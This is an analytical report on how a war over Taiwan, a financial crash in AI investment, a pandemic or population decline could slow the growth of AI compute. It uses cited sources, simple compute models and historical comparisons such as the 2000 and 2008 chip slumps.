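Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz was still far from normal in early December 2026. Saul, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran* that a June agreement to end the war had broken down and Iran had resumed its attacks on ships. The number of ships crossing with their tracking transponders on was 6% of the prewar number, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026).

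That figure understates the traffic, because many ships now sail with their transponders off. In early October, crude oil exports through the strait were only about 40% below their pre-war level. Qatar's gas shipments had recovered to about half their pre-war level by November, according to gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026). Cabral (2026) reported in *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule* that Qatar expects to restart the damaged units at Ras Laffan by mid-2029. Helium supply could take as long to recover fully.

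Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 caused a similar scare over neon, which chipmakers use in some of the lasers that print circuits. Ukrainian companies supplied roughly half of the purified neon for this purpose, and the two largest stopped production. Prices rose sharply. Chipmakers used their stocks, bought neon elsewhere and recycled more of it, and no large loss of chip output followed.

In both cases chipmakers could replace the missing gas because their factories still worked and ships could still reach them. A war over Taiwan might both shut down the factories and stop ships from reaching them.

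### Taiwan's share of production

Taiwan controls more than 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, according to Thornhill (2026) in *The chips chokehold that could end the investment boom*. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) write in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that it accounts for virtually all of the advanced chips needed for the world's leading AI models.

The factories are spread over three areas. At the time of the 2024 earthquake, Tainan, in the south, had 58% of Taiwan's advanced logic capacity, and Taichung and Hsinchu had most of the rest, according to TechInsights' *Taiwan Earthquake Expected to Have a Short-Term Impact*. A single strike would therefore be unlikely to stop all production, but a blockade of the island could.

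TSMC's factory in Arizona began making 4-nanometre chips in 2025, including chips for Nvidia. The factory's chips still have to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. If Taiwan were cut off, Arizona could keep making logic dies, but most of them could not become finished AI chips until someone packaged them elsewhere. TSMC plans to build packaging plants in Arizona, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the US is unlikely to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030. Vision of Humanity cites a projection that American chipmaking capacity will roughly triple by 2032, but expects Taiwan to remain critical for the most advanced chips.

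Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives to TSMC. Stratechery judges that Intel has almost caught up. The bigger obstacle is that getting a chip to work on a new manufacturing process takes years. The designer has to adapt the circuits to the new factory's rules and order new masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern), and the factory has to reduce the number of defective chips.

The present shortage of TSMC's wafers may reduce this delay, because it gives chip designers a reason to try TSMC's competitors. If Samsung or Intel were already making an AI chip when a war began, the chip's designer would avoid much of the delay.

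### Blockade and invasion

In a blockade, Chinese ships and aircraft would stop traffic to and from Taiwan. Chip factories there could soon run short of electricity, since Taiwan's gas reserves last only days. But the buildings, machines and engineers would survive. A wafer takes roughly three months to pass through a factory, so a blockade that stopped production for six months would interrupt chip deliveries for about nine.

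China could also use a blockade to gain control of TSMC. In a scenario from the Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon*, China closes the island's air and sea routes, TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion, and buyers with Chinese state credit bid for 51% of the company. China promises to protect traffic to the island if TSMC and Taiwan's government accept. The US would find this harder to resist than an invasion, because it might have to fire the first shot. Chip shipments could then resume, but China would have a say in who received them.

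An invasion of Taiwan could destroy its chip factories. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, examined how Taiwan might keep China from using them. They thought a threat to demolish the factories would not deter China, because control of Taiwan matters more to it than chips. Sabotage seemed more credible to them. Engineers could contaminate the lithography machines' mirrors and lasers or ruin the masks, and some might do so without orders. Taiwan could also evacuate the few engineers whose knowledge is hardest to replace, but it would have to identify them and resist the invasion long enough to move them.

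China would struggle to run captured factories even if they were intact, because lithography machines need constant attention and foreign parts. Eric Breckenfeld, then at the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, doubted that ASML would send its engineers to help an occupier. He was interviewed for ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, recorded after Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan.

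A conflict would also reduce the money available for AI. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) cites a Bloomberg forecast that a blockade would cut world output by 5%, about as much as the financial crisis of 2008–09. A war between the US and China would cut it by nearly 10%.

### From factories to data centres

If Taiwan's chip factories stopped tomorrow, AI services would continue. Most of the chips already in use are in other countries and would keep running as long as they had electricity. Developers could still use them to train models and run experiments.

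New deliveries would stop over the following weeks. Chips already in warehouses or on ships would still arrive, but unfinished wafers would be stuck in Taiwan. South Korean factories could keep making HBM, but there would be few logic dies to attach it to. Developers would have half-built data centres and power contracts but no chips to install.

Repairs would become a problem more slowly. Chips and their supporting equipment sometimes fail, so operators would use up their spares and then take parts from other machines. They would also keep old chips longer.

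Production would recover as factories elsewhere adapted their lines and new ones opened, but a new factory would help little without enough memory chips and packaging capacity to match its output.

A simple calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute when the war begins, and that without a war the total would grow 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, 60 of the 100 units arrived in the year before the war. Suppose also that:

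- no chips already in use are destroyed, but 5% of them fail each year;
- factories outside Taiwan supply 6 units a year for three years, a tenth of the pre-war rate;
- in the fourth year, production returns to 60 units, and it grows 2.5-fold a year after that.

| End of year | Compute without war | Compute with war | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 101 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 625 | 102 | 2.0 |
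| 3 | 1,560 | 103 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3,910 | 158 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 9,770 | 300 | 3.8 |

In the first three years, the few new chips roughly replace those that fail, so total compute is roughly frozen. When production recovers, compute keeps falling further behind where it would have been without the war, because the factories restart at the output of the year before the war. The delay in compute eventually settles at about four years. The AI Futures Model's results for a freeze suggest that the delay to AI itself would depend mostly on how close developers already were to automating their research.

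The size of the shortfall depends on how fast compute would otherwise have grown. After three years the world has a fifteenth of the compute it would have had, but it would have nearly an eighth if compute had only been doubling each year. By then the delay is about three years in both cases.

Partial recovery would make little difference. If factories outside Taiwan reached half the pre-war rate in the third year, total compute at the end of that year would be 127 units instead of 103, and the world would still be 2.7 years behind. In a worse case, with no production and 10% of chips failing each year, 73 units would remain by then.

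### How long recovery would take

The three-year gap in this example is an assumption. Published estimates of the recovery time range from 20 months to about 15 years, but they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Time for other firms to catch up with TSMC | A report cited in a web post |
| 2–3 years | Time to build a new factory | TSMC's chief executive |
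| 3 years | Halt in iPhone production after a missile strike on Hsinchu | A Taiwanese science-park researcher |
| 3–5 years | Time until a new factory is operating | IntelliNews |
| At least 10 years | Technology lost if Taiwan's engineers are unavailable | Breckenfeld |
| Perhaps 15 years | World chip production at the level of the early 2000s | ChinaTalk |

The shortest estimate comes from *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a web post that cites a report for it but doesn't give the reasoning. A competitor could also match TSMC's technology long before it could make enough chips to replace TSMC's output.

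The longest estimate, 15 years, comes from the introduction to ChinaTalk's interview. The introduction assumes that war or an embargo destroys Taiwan's entire chip industry, including suppliers of specialised materials, and gives no model or calculation to support the figure. Breckenfeld's estimate in the same interview is also for a worst case, in which the world loses Taiwan's engineers as well as its factories.

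The estimates in between are better grounded, because they rest on how long factories take to build. TSMC's chief executive said in January 2026 that this takes two to three years. IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* gives three to five years, if labour, materials and machines are available. The estimate for Hsinchu, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome inspired missile protection*, covers a single missile and one industrial park.

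Replacement lithography machines might not be available. Yadav and Reason cite a figure that TSMC owned half of all ASML machines. If a war destroyed those in Taiwan, ASML would have to replace many of them while customers in other countries were also trying to expand. Even in peacetime, delivery takes a year or more.

AI chip production could recover sooner than the rest of the chip industry. AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025, and up to 10% of leading-edge capacity would survive outside Taiwan. If AI companies outbid phone makers for that capacity, or governments gave them priority, they could regain much of their 2025 supply of logic dies once they had adapted their designs. The dies would still need packaging, and AI's use of advanced logic has grown since 2025.

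If Taiwan's factories were destroyed but many of its engineers escaped, AI chip production would probably take three to five years to return to its pre-war level. It could take a decade if the engineers were lost too. A short blockade that left the factories undamaged might set production back by less than a year.

### The odds

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reports that Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet mostly with play money, put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. These odds imply a 19% chance of an invasion in 2028 or 2029 if none happens earlier. They may have changed since the post was written, which was before mid-June 2026, because it gives Xi Jinping's age as 72. Its author, who claims no expertise on China, thought the 22% was a bit high and had bet accordingly.

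These odds probably leave out blockades, and a full blockade could halt chip exports without an invasion. Other markets give higher odds of a more limited conflict, but such a conflict might not cut off Taiwan's chips. China could, for example, seize a small outlying island without stopping any shipments.

Xi has ordered China's armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, but the order doesn't mean he has decided to attack. They also list reasons for caution, including a fragile economy, corruption scandals in the armed forces and little recent combat experience.

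Progress in AI could make war more likely. If Chinese leaders believed the US was about to gain a decisive advantage, they would have a stronger motive to cut off its supply of chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that this motive will weaken as the US becomes less dependent on Taiwan, so China might prefer to act early.

### Could a war speed up AI?

Governments at war might treat AI as a weapon and spend far more on it. During the Second World War, after Japan seized most of the world's rubber plantations, the US government paid for a synthetic rubber industry that replaced most of the lost supply within about three years. In a war over Taiwan, governments could similarly pay for chip factories, waive permits and guarantee purchases, so investors would no longer need to worry about whether demand would last.

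But governments could not quickly buy chips that nobody was making, however much they spent. In the first years, they could only redistribute existing chips. They could order companies to serve fewer customers and use the freed chips for research, or give one developer its competitors' data centres.

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a speculative web post, assumes that such a merger would multiply the leading American developer's compute by 2.5. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year, this gain equals about seven months of growth, and the government could do it only once. The gain would still matter if the developer was only months away from automating AI research.

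Pooling would also bring together researchers and methods that companies now keep from one another. But wartime secrecy could stop countries from sharing ideas, and recession could reduce the private investment that pays for most AI development. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes a scenario in which leaders suddenly recognise AI's military value, start secret crash programmes and attack each other's chip factories and data centres. Severe enough sabotage could significantly delay advanced AI.

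A war could therefore speed up AI progress for a few months, most plausibly if it began shortly before an important breakthrough. Over several years, the loss of new chips would almost certainly outweigh the extra effort, unless automated research no longer needed more compute.

### Who would lose more

The US would lose more future compute than China, because American companies design and buy most of the AI chips that Taiwan makes. China would also lose compute, because foreign chips have supplied nearly three-quarters of its total, by the rough count given earlier. The US would almost certainly end legal chip sales to China and tighten its controls on smuggling and rented chips.

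China's own chip factories would become much more important. Claus Aasholm, a semiconductor analyst, has suggested that China might even plan to destroy TSMC's factories instead of capturing them (Tom's Hardware, *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC*). But China's factories are not ready to replace Taiwan's. The head of Taiwan's National Science Council says they are more than ten years behind, while others estimate three years (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC*).

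The earlier example shows roughly how quickly the American lead might shrink. Suppose the US starts with 90 of the 100 units of compute and China with 10, which matches Parrack's estimate of a ninefold gap. If the US were cut off from Taiwan, it might receive about 5 units a year. Nvidia's output is roughly 25 times Huawei's, so Huawei would make about 2 units a year.

Ignoring failures, after three years the US would have 105 units of compute and China 16, so the US would have 6.6 times as much as China, down from 9 times. If Huawei made 2 units in the first year and doubled its output in each of the next two, China would have 24 units, and the US would still have 4.4 times as much.

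In one simulation in *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a war in March 2026 cuts chip deliveries to American companies to less than a tenth, and by mid-2028 the leading Chinese developer has done as much computing as its American competitor. But the simulation assumes that the Chinese developer's compute keeps growing fivefold a year throughout the war. China could hardly achieve that with its own chips, given its shortage of HBM. Its factories also use foreign machines and materials, which sanctions or an American blockade could cut off.

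In a peace settlement, China might demand access to Taiwan's factories or an end to export controls, and an American government that placed little value on its lead in AI might agree. China could then gain more compute from the settlement than from the destruction of TSMC's factories.

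## Financial crash and recession

After a financial crash, factories could still make chips but fewer customers could pay for them, whereas a war over Taiwan would leave AI companies with money but few chips to buy. Share prices have already fallen, with Nvidia losing 47.5% of its value between 6 October and 20 November 2026 (Bomey 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). But Nvidia raised its revenue forecast in the last week of that period, after reporting very strong demand for its chips.

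### How money becomes compute

AI companies pay for compute with cash from their existing businesses, with borrowed money and by selling shares.

Cash from existing businesses is the largest source of funding. Free cash flow is what remains of that cash after capital expenditure. In the third quarter of 2026, it was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet (Google's parent), −$2.1 billion at Meta and $18.6 billion at Microsoft, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The financial site CFi.CN puts the four companies' combined figure at −$25 billion. Their capital expenditure was about $210 billion, so their operations must have produced roughly $185 billion.

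This shortfall is new. In mid-2025 the biggest spenders used 60% of their operating cash for capital expenditure, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the four companies' capital expenditure grew 108% and their operating cash only 10.4%. Yicai cites a forecast by S&P Global Ratings that six of the largest spenders will have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027. These companies are not about to run out of money. Meta alone holds over $82 billion in cash and securities, according to Phillips (2026), *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*. But further growth in their spending now depends on investors and lenders.

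Borrowing matters most to "neoclouds", companies that buy AI chips and rent them out. CoreWeave, one of the largest, owed $35.6 billion in June 2026 (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026). Stronger companies can borrow more. SpaceX, for example, has arranged a lease of AI chips worth up to $51.3 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, 2026).

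Three companies raised about $183 billion from share sales within six months. SpaceX raised about $75 billion in June and the memory maker SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion in July, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Contracts link all this money together. An AI developer promises to rent computing power for several years, a neocloud uses that promise to get a loan, and the loan pays for chips. CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan at 7%, for example, is backed by a contract with Meta. Nvidia also supports neoclouds, in some cases by agreeing to pay for capacity they can't rent out. It has more than $170 billion at risk in neoclouds, according to The Information.

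Much of the structure therefore depends on the developers' ability to pay. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, while Anthropic lost $567 million, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 even if its revenue triples.

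OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to spend far more than they earn. OpenAI has $750 billion of computing commitments through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Anthropic has $900.9 billion of infrastructure commitments and had $33.2 billion of revenue in nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic's commitments equal about 20 years of revenue.

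### A fall in share prices

When share prices fall, companies that sell shares to pay their bills cut back first. OpenAI has already reduced its latest share sale to $20 billion and given investors more time to decide. It also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

The largest buyers of chips can keep spending for longer. In late October, three weeks into the decline, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had barely changed their 2026 spending plans since July, according to Fitzgerald. But those plans predate the worst of the decline in November, and the companies had already spent most of the year's money, so their plans for 2027 will be a better test.

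In *AI stocks could crash* (Todd, 2024), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calculated from option prices that Nvidia had about a 15% chance of losing more than half its value within a year. A fall of that size in AI shares might add a couple of years to his estimate of when transformative AI would arrive.

In a later exchange, a reader objected to Todd that AI progress is unusually sensitive to investment, because it relies on exponential growth in compute and in the number of researchers. Apple, by contrast, held over $250 billion of cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so losing investors would hardly have slowed the iPhone. Todd replied that prices could crash without investment falling much, because the big cloud companies' revenues hold up well in a downturn. He added that past investment has "baked in" a lot of compute growth, so a cut might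 take a couple of years to have an effect.

Recent history partly supports Todd. Training compute kept growing about fivefold a year even as Nvidia's shares fell 60% in 2022. But AI was then a small part of the big companies' spending. Todd has since conceded that much more of the investment now relies on debt and that capital expenditure has grown relative to revenue.

Investors could slow the growth of compute just by refusing to increase spending. If companies spent the same amount on chips every year, the compute they bought would grow only about 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

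Shareholders may even reward companies for spending less on AI. One day in September, Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that investors had begun to separate companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it.

### A credit failure among data-centre builders

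Lenders became nervous in October 2026. The yield on a CoreWeave bond issued in June rose from 9.675% to about 15%. The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a 63% chance of default within five years, according to 董's *Coreweave是否会引爆美国垃圾债市场？*. Such prices include a premium for bearing risk, so the true probability is probably lower.

Projects that have not yet secured funding would stop first. In December, several were already waiting for a government agreement, an Nvidia guarantee or share capital that nobody had raised. Elon Musk has written that debt markets have "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres (Feeley 2026, *Are the Neoclouds Done?*). Musk's company competes with the neoclouds, but bond prices are consistent with his claim.

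董 describes 20 high-yield bonds, each of which funds one data-centre project and is repaid from one tenant's rent. Investors wanted a yield about 4 percentage points above that on safe debt when the tenant was CoreWeave, 2 points when Google backed the rent and 1.5 when the tenant was Amazon. The stage of construction also mattered, with a premium of 2.2 points on a CoreWeave site due for completion in October 2026 and 5.6 on one due in 2028. A lender who has paid for a nearly finished site has good reason to finish it, whereas a site due in 2028 still needs most of its chips.

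The 20 bonds total $45.6 billion and pay for sites with 4,063 megawatts of computing equipment, enough for about 2.4 million H100s with their supporting equipment. The compute at risk is therefore roughly 12% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI compute in May 2026, or six weeks of growth at 2.5-fold a year. Newer chips do more with the same power, but even three times as much compute would equal only about four months of growth.

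The damage would be greater if the failure spread to stronger companies. Oracle's credit rating is near the lowest that many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold, so a downgrade would force them to sell its bonds. Higher borrowing costs could then stop much larger projects. If neoclouds failed, Nvidia would have to honour its guarantees while its sales were falling, leaving it with less money to support other customers.

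### What happens to a bankrupt company's chips

AI chips can still be used after their owner fails. An expert quoted in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) expects a new owner to take control of them and rent them out at a different price. Some loan contracts provide for this. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) reports that if xAI defaults on a loan from 2025, its lenders can take over the original Colossus data centre, with 200,000 AI chips, and rent it to other developers until they have recovered their money.

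The new owner would have a strong reason to keep the chips running. An H100 costs about $29,000, but electricity for the chip and its share of the other equipment costs about $1,200 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Rents could fall very far before switching it off would save money. Poor maintenance is the greater risk. McNulty points out that about 9% of such chips fail each year and that a cluster can lose much of its value if the engineers who know its quirks leave.

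If outside customers rented fewer chips after a crash, the spare chips could be used for research. A contributor to the forum discussion *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* expects Google, Microsoft and Amazon to use them for their own projects or for partners such as Anthropic. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* suggests that a developer with enough money could buy compute for "cents on the dollar" and speed up its research. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year, a developer that doubled its share of the world's chips would gain the equivalent of about five months of growth. A wave of bankruptcies could therefore help the richest developers at first, even while total compute grew more slowly.

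### A general recession

In a general recession, AI companies would lose customers as well as investors. Advertising spending, which supplies nearly all of Meta's revenue and most of Google's, usually falls early. Employers might cancel AI subscriptions, though some would buy more AI to replace staff.

Steady revenue would not guarantee steady investment. Google's revenue rose about 9% in 2009, during the financial crisis, but the company cut capital expenditure by about two-thirds, from $2.4 billion to $0.8 billion. It then spent $4 billion in 2010. This weakens Todd's argument, because Google's revenue held up as Todd would expect and investment still fell sharply, although only briefly.

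Companies can postpone new buildings and chip orders more easily than they can get out of contracts they have already signed. Existing purchase commitments, such as Google's, would sustain some spending for years, but a customer in serious financial trouble would renegotiate.

S&P Global's *AI Bubble Bursting Would Wipe Out 2.5 Million Jobs* (2025) models a crash that starts with AI shares. It assumes that a sharp sell-off spreads to the whole market, heavily indebted technology companies default, the sector lays off many workers and banks restrict lending. The S&P 500 then loses more than half its value and the US loses over 2.5 million jobs, but avoids a recession. Companies also cut spending on innovation, though the published results don't include an estimate of how far AI investment would fall.

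Others expect more economic damage. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), calculated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com crash of 2000 would cost American households over $20 trillion and foreign investors $15 trillion. Deutsche Bank warned in September 2025 that the US might already be in recession without AI spending. If so, an AI crash could cause a recession that cuts AI investment further.

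### What happened after 2000 and 2008

Before the dot-com crash of 2000, telecom companies laid fibre-optic cable in the belief that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. It was only doubling each year, as the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, quoted by Transformer, noticed at the time. Several cable companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost at least 90% of their peak value. American telecom investment fell by about half between 2000 and 2003, but traffic kept growing rapidly because so much of the new cable was still unused.

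Chip spending fell sharply too. The table uses worldwide figures from the industry's statistics groups, WSTS and SEMI.

| Spending | Peak | Low | Fall | Back above the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, dot-com crash | $204 billion (2000) | $139 billion (2001) | 32% | 2004 |
| Chipmaking machines, dot-com crash | $48 billion (2000) | $20 billion (2002) | 59% | 2017 |
| Chips, 2008 crisis | $256 billion (2007) | $226 billion (2009) | 11% | 2010 |
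| Chipmaking machines, 2008 crisis | $43 billion (2007) | $16 billion (2009) | 63% | 2011 |

In both slumps, chipmakers cut investment in new capacity far more than their customers cut chip purchases. A crash could therefore slow the growth of compute twice, first when customers buy fewer chips and again when demand recovers and there are too few factories to meet it. The memory shortage of 2026 began in much the same way, after memory makers cut investment in 2023.

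The comparison with fibre is limited because AI hardware loses value faster. The ducts that hold fibre last for decades, and owners can cheaply replace the cable inside them. AI data centres may have a useful life of only three to five years, according to Transformer. Even a working AI chip soon loses value as better ones appear. The average rent for an H100 fell about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, Feeley reports, though the 2026 shortage pushed rents back up.

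AI also has less spare capacity. Internet companies could grow for years on unused cable that others had paid for, but AI developers already use nearly all the chips they can get. Even if a crash left half the world's AI chips idle, using them again would only double the compute in use, which is less than a year's growth at the current rate. On the other hand, demand for AI computing still exceeds supply, while the telecom companies had overestimated demand.

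### How much compute a slump would cost

As in the war example, the world starts with 100 units of AI compute, 60 of them added in the past year, and purchases normally grow 2.5-fold a year. The next table shows what happens if purchases stall or fall, then resume growing at the old rate from their new level. It ignores chip failures.

| Purchases of compute | Total after two years | Behind after two years | Eventual delay |
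|---|---|---|---|
| No slump | 625 | – | – |
| No growth for one year | 310 | 9 months | 1 year |
| A third lower for one year | 240 | 12 months | 1.4 years |
| A third lower for two years | 180 | 16 months | 2.4 years |
| 60% lower for two years | 148 | 19 months | 3 years |

A fall of a third would be similar to the one chipmakers suffered in 2001. If it lasted two years, compute would eventually be more than two years behind, compared with about four years in the war example. Total compute would still grow every year, and idle factories might let purchases recover faster than the table assumes, as happened in 2010. AI progress could be delayed by less than compute, especially if AI systems were already doing most of the research.

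### How slower progress could cause a crash

A slowdown in AI could cause a crash as well as result from one. The IMF has warned that disappointing earnings and productivity gains from AI could make technology shares fall abruptly and end the investment boom. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes a scenario in which models improve more slowly, investors lose faith, and American developers raise prices and turn to military contracts. In this scenario, China's developers suffer less because they have more state funding and cheaper models.

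Developers' revenue probably depends on continued progress. If the best models stopped improving, competitors that are now four to nine months behind would catch up and could offer the same service for less. OpenAI would then be unlikely to triple its revenue, and without that revenue it could not pay for the computing power it has promised to rent. Neoclouds would struggle to repay their loans, lenders would refuse new ones, and developers would have less compute to restart progress.

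The delay between investment and compute weakens this loop. Todd's critic came to doubt that low investment and slow progress would strongly reinforce each other, because chips from earlier investment would keep arriving for a couple of years and might bring new advances. But those chips could also add to lenders' losses. If they arrived when demand was weak, they would push rents down and bankrupt more of the companies that had borrowed to buy them, as surplus fibre did after 2000.

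AI shares can also crash while AI is improving. Todd thought a crash might follow if AI revenue failed to double in a year, for example because companies were slow to adopt the technology. Chatham House's scenario started from the claim that language models had plateaued, but AI shares fell in 2026 even though the models were improving rapidly. When Nvidia lost another 7.4% on 4 December, investors were asking whether AI companies could earn enough to cover their infrastructure commitments, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026).

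## Pandemics, population decline and legal limits

Chip production and AI training both grew through the COVID-19 pandemic. A much deadlier pandemic could stop chip factories, though probably for months, not years. Population decline happens over decades, so AI may automate research before the decline has much effect. A law could halt training at once, but a fixed limit on training compute would restrict AI progress less as algorithms improve.

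### Chips and AI training during COVID-19

World chip output rose every year from 2020 to 2022. The sales figures in the table come from the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2021 State of the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2021) and *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 3.2% in 2022 Despite Second-Half Slowdown* (2023). The wafer figures, which price increases don't affect, come from SEMI (2021) and *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Set New Records in 2022* (2023).

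| Year | Chip sales | Silicon wafers shipped (million square inches) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $412 billion | 11,810 |
| 2020 | $440 billion | 12,407 |
| 2021 | $556 billion | 14,165 |
| 2022 | $574 billion | 14,713 |

The chip shortage during the pandemic came mainly from swings in demand. Some customers cut their chip orders in early 2020, just as people working and studying at home began to buy more electronics. Sales of chips for computers rose 21% that year, while sales to carmakers swung sharply and ended the year slightly down. When demand for cars recovered, chip factories were already running at full capacity.

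By 2021, buyers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than 5, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022). With so little in reserve, a two- or three-week closure at a foreign chip plant could shut an American factory. The department also reported that carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars than expected in 2021. The worst shortages were of older kinds of chips, which AI training doesn't use.

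Chipmakers persuaded governments to class their plants as essential, which kept many of them open during lockdowns. The industry normally counts 80% of capacity as full use, but its factories ran above 90% from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021. TSMC's most advanced lines now lack that spare capacity because they already run near or above 100%.

AI developers did well in these years. Nvidia's revenue rose 53% in the year to January 2021 (NVIDIA, 2021), partly because it had bought the networking company Mellanox. A year later, its quarterly data-centre sales were up another 71%, which the company attributed to AI (RCR Wireless' *Nvidia reports record Q4, FY21 revenue on strong data center growth*).

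Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models* estimates that training compute grew about 4.4-fold a year between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, close to its usual rate. Developers trained only two models with more than 10²³ FLOP in 2020 but released over 40 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* (2024).

This record is only partly reassuring, because AI training used a tiny share of the world's chips in 2020. AI now uses nearly all high-bandwidth memory, so a loss of production would affect AI developers much sooner.

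### A much deadlier pandemic

A coronavirus outbreak in Taiwan in June 2021 shows how absent workers affect a chip plant. King Yuan Electronics tests and packages chips for customers that include Nvidia (AFP, *Taiwan tech sector hit by coronavirus outbreak*, 2021). The government quarantined all of the company's roughly 2,000 foreign workers, about 30% of its staff, and King Yuan briefly closed its main plants (Ellis and Wang, 2021). It moved local workers into the empty jobs but still expected output to fall by 30–35% that month (Taipei Times, 2021).

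A third of one month's output is less than 3% of a year's production. If every chip factory in the world lost a third of its output for two months, the world would lose 5% to 6% of a year's production, or about three weeks' worth. A pandemic would have to keep far more people away from work, or for much longer, to seriously slow the growth of compute.

A disease that killed a large share of the people it infected might do that. Workers could refuse to come in, even if governments classed their plants as essential. Absences would also vary between plants, and the worst-affected step would limit the output of finished AI chips. A factory that couldn't staff its safety systems would have to close completely.

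Specialist engineers would be harder to replace than production workers. Before 2020, engineers from the German company ZEISS travelled to chip factories to maintain the lenses in lithography machines. When travel restrictions stopped them, ASML trained its own local engineers to do the work, and experts helped solve machine faults remotely. The share of critical service jobs that local staff could cover rose from less than 70% to more than 90%. ASML's sales still grew by €2.2 billion in 2020. But remote experts need a trained person beside the machine, and in a severe pandemic the local engineers might be ill too.

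A power failure could do the most harm. Even a short power cut can ruin the wafers inside a chip factory. Taiwan's power stations run on imported fuel, so they depend on ship crews and port workers as well as their own staff. Operators can protect a few essential workers, as New York's grid operator did in 2020 by housing control-room staff on site, but they can't do this for everyone who delivers fuel and repairs lines. If the power failed where data centres are, the world would lose the use of chips it already had, and available compute would fall rather than just stop growing.

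Demand might also fall, because a pandemic that killed many working-age people would probably cause a deep recession. Recovery should still be faster than after a war over Taiwan, because the factories would be intact and most of the engineers would survive. If chip purchases stopped growing for a year and then grew at their old rate, compute would eventually be about a year behind its earlier trend, as in the milder slump described earlier.

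Few forecasters have put a number on this risk. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, gave a 10% chance that a pandemic would prevent AI from doing nearly all valuable work for what human workers would cost by 2043, if it was otherwise on course to do so. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is about 0.5% a year. The 10% is a judgement and doesn't come from a model of chip production. They expected progress in AI and biotechnology to lower the risk from natural pandemics and raise the risk from engineered ones.

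### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Population decline could slow AI by reducing the number of people who make discoveries. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) works out what happens to living standards if the population keeps shrinking. Fertility in rich countries is already too low to keep their populations stable without immigration.

The model has the same form as Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms, with people in place of experiment compute:

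growth of A = k × Nᵘ ÷ Aᵛ

A is now the stock of ideas and N is the population. As before, u sets how much the extra input helps, and v sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Income per person rises in proportion to A.

In the simplest version, u is 1 and v is 0, so ideas never get harder to find and growth is proportional to population. Suppose income grows 1% in the first year and the population shrinks by 1% a year. The growth rate also falls by 1% a year, to 0.99%, 0.98% and so on. Total future growth is therefore finite, and income levels off at 2.7 times its starting value, whereas with a constant population it would grow for ever.

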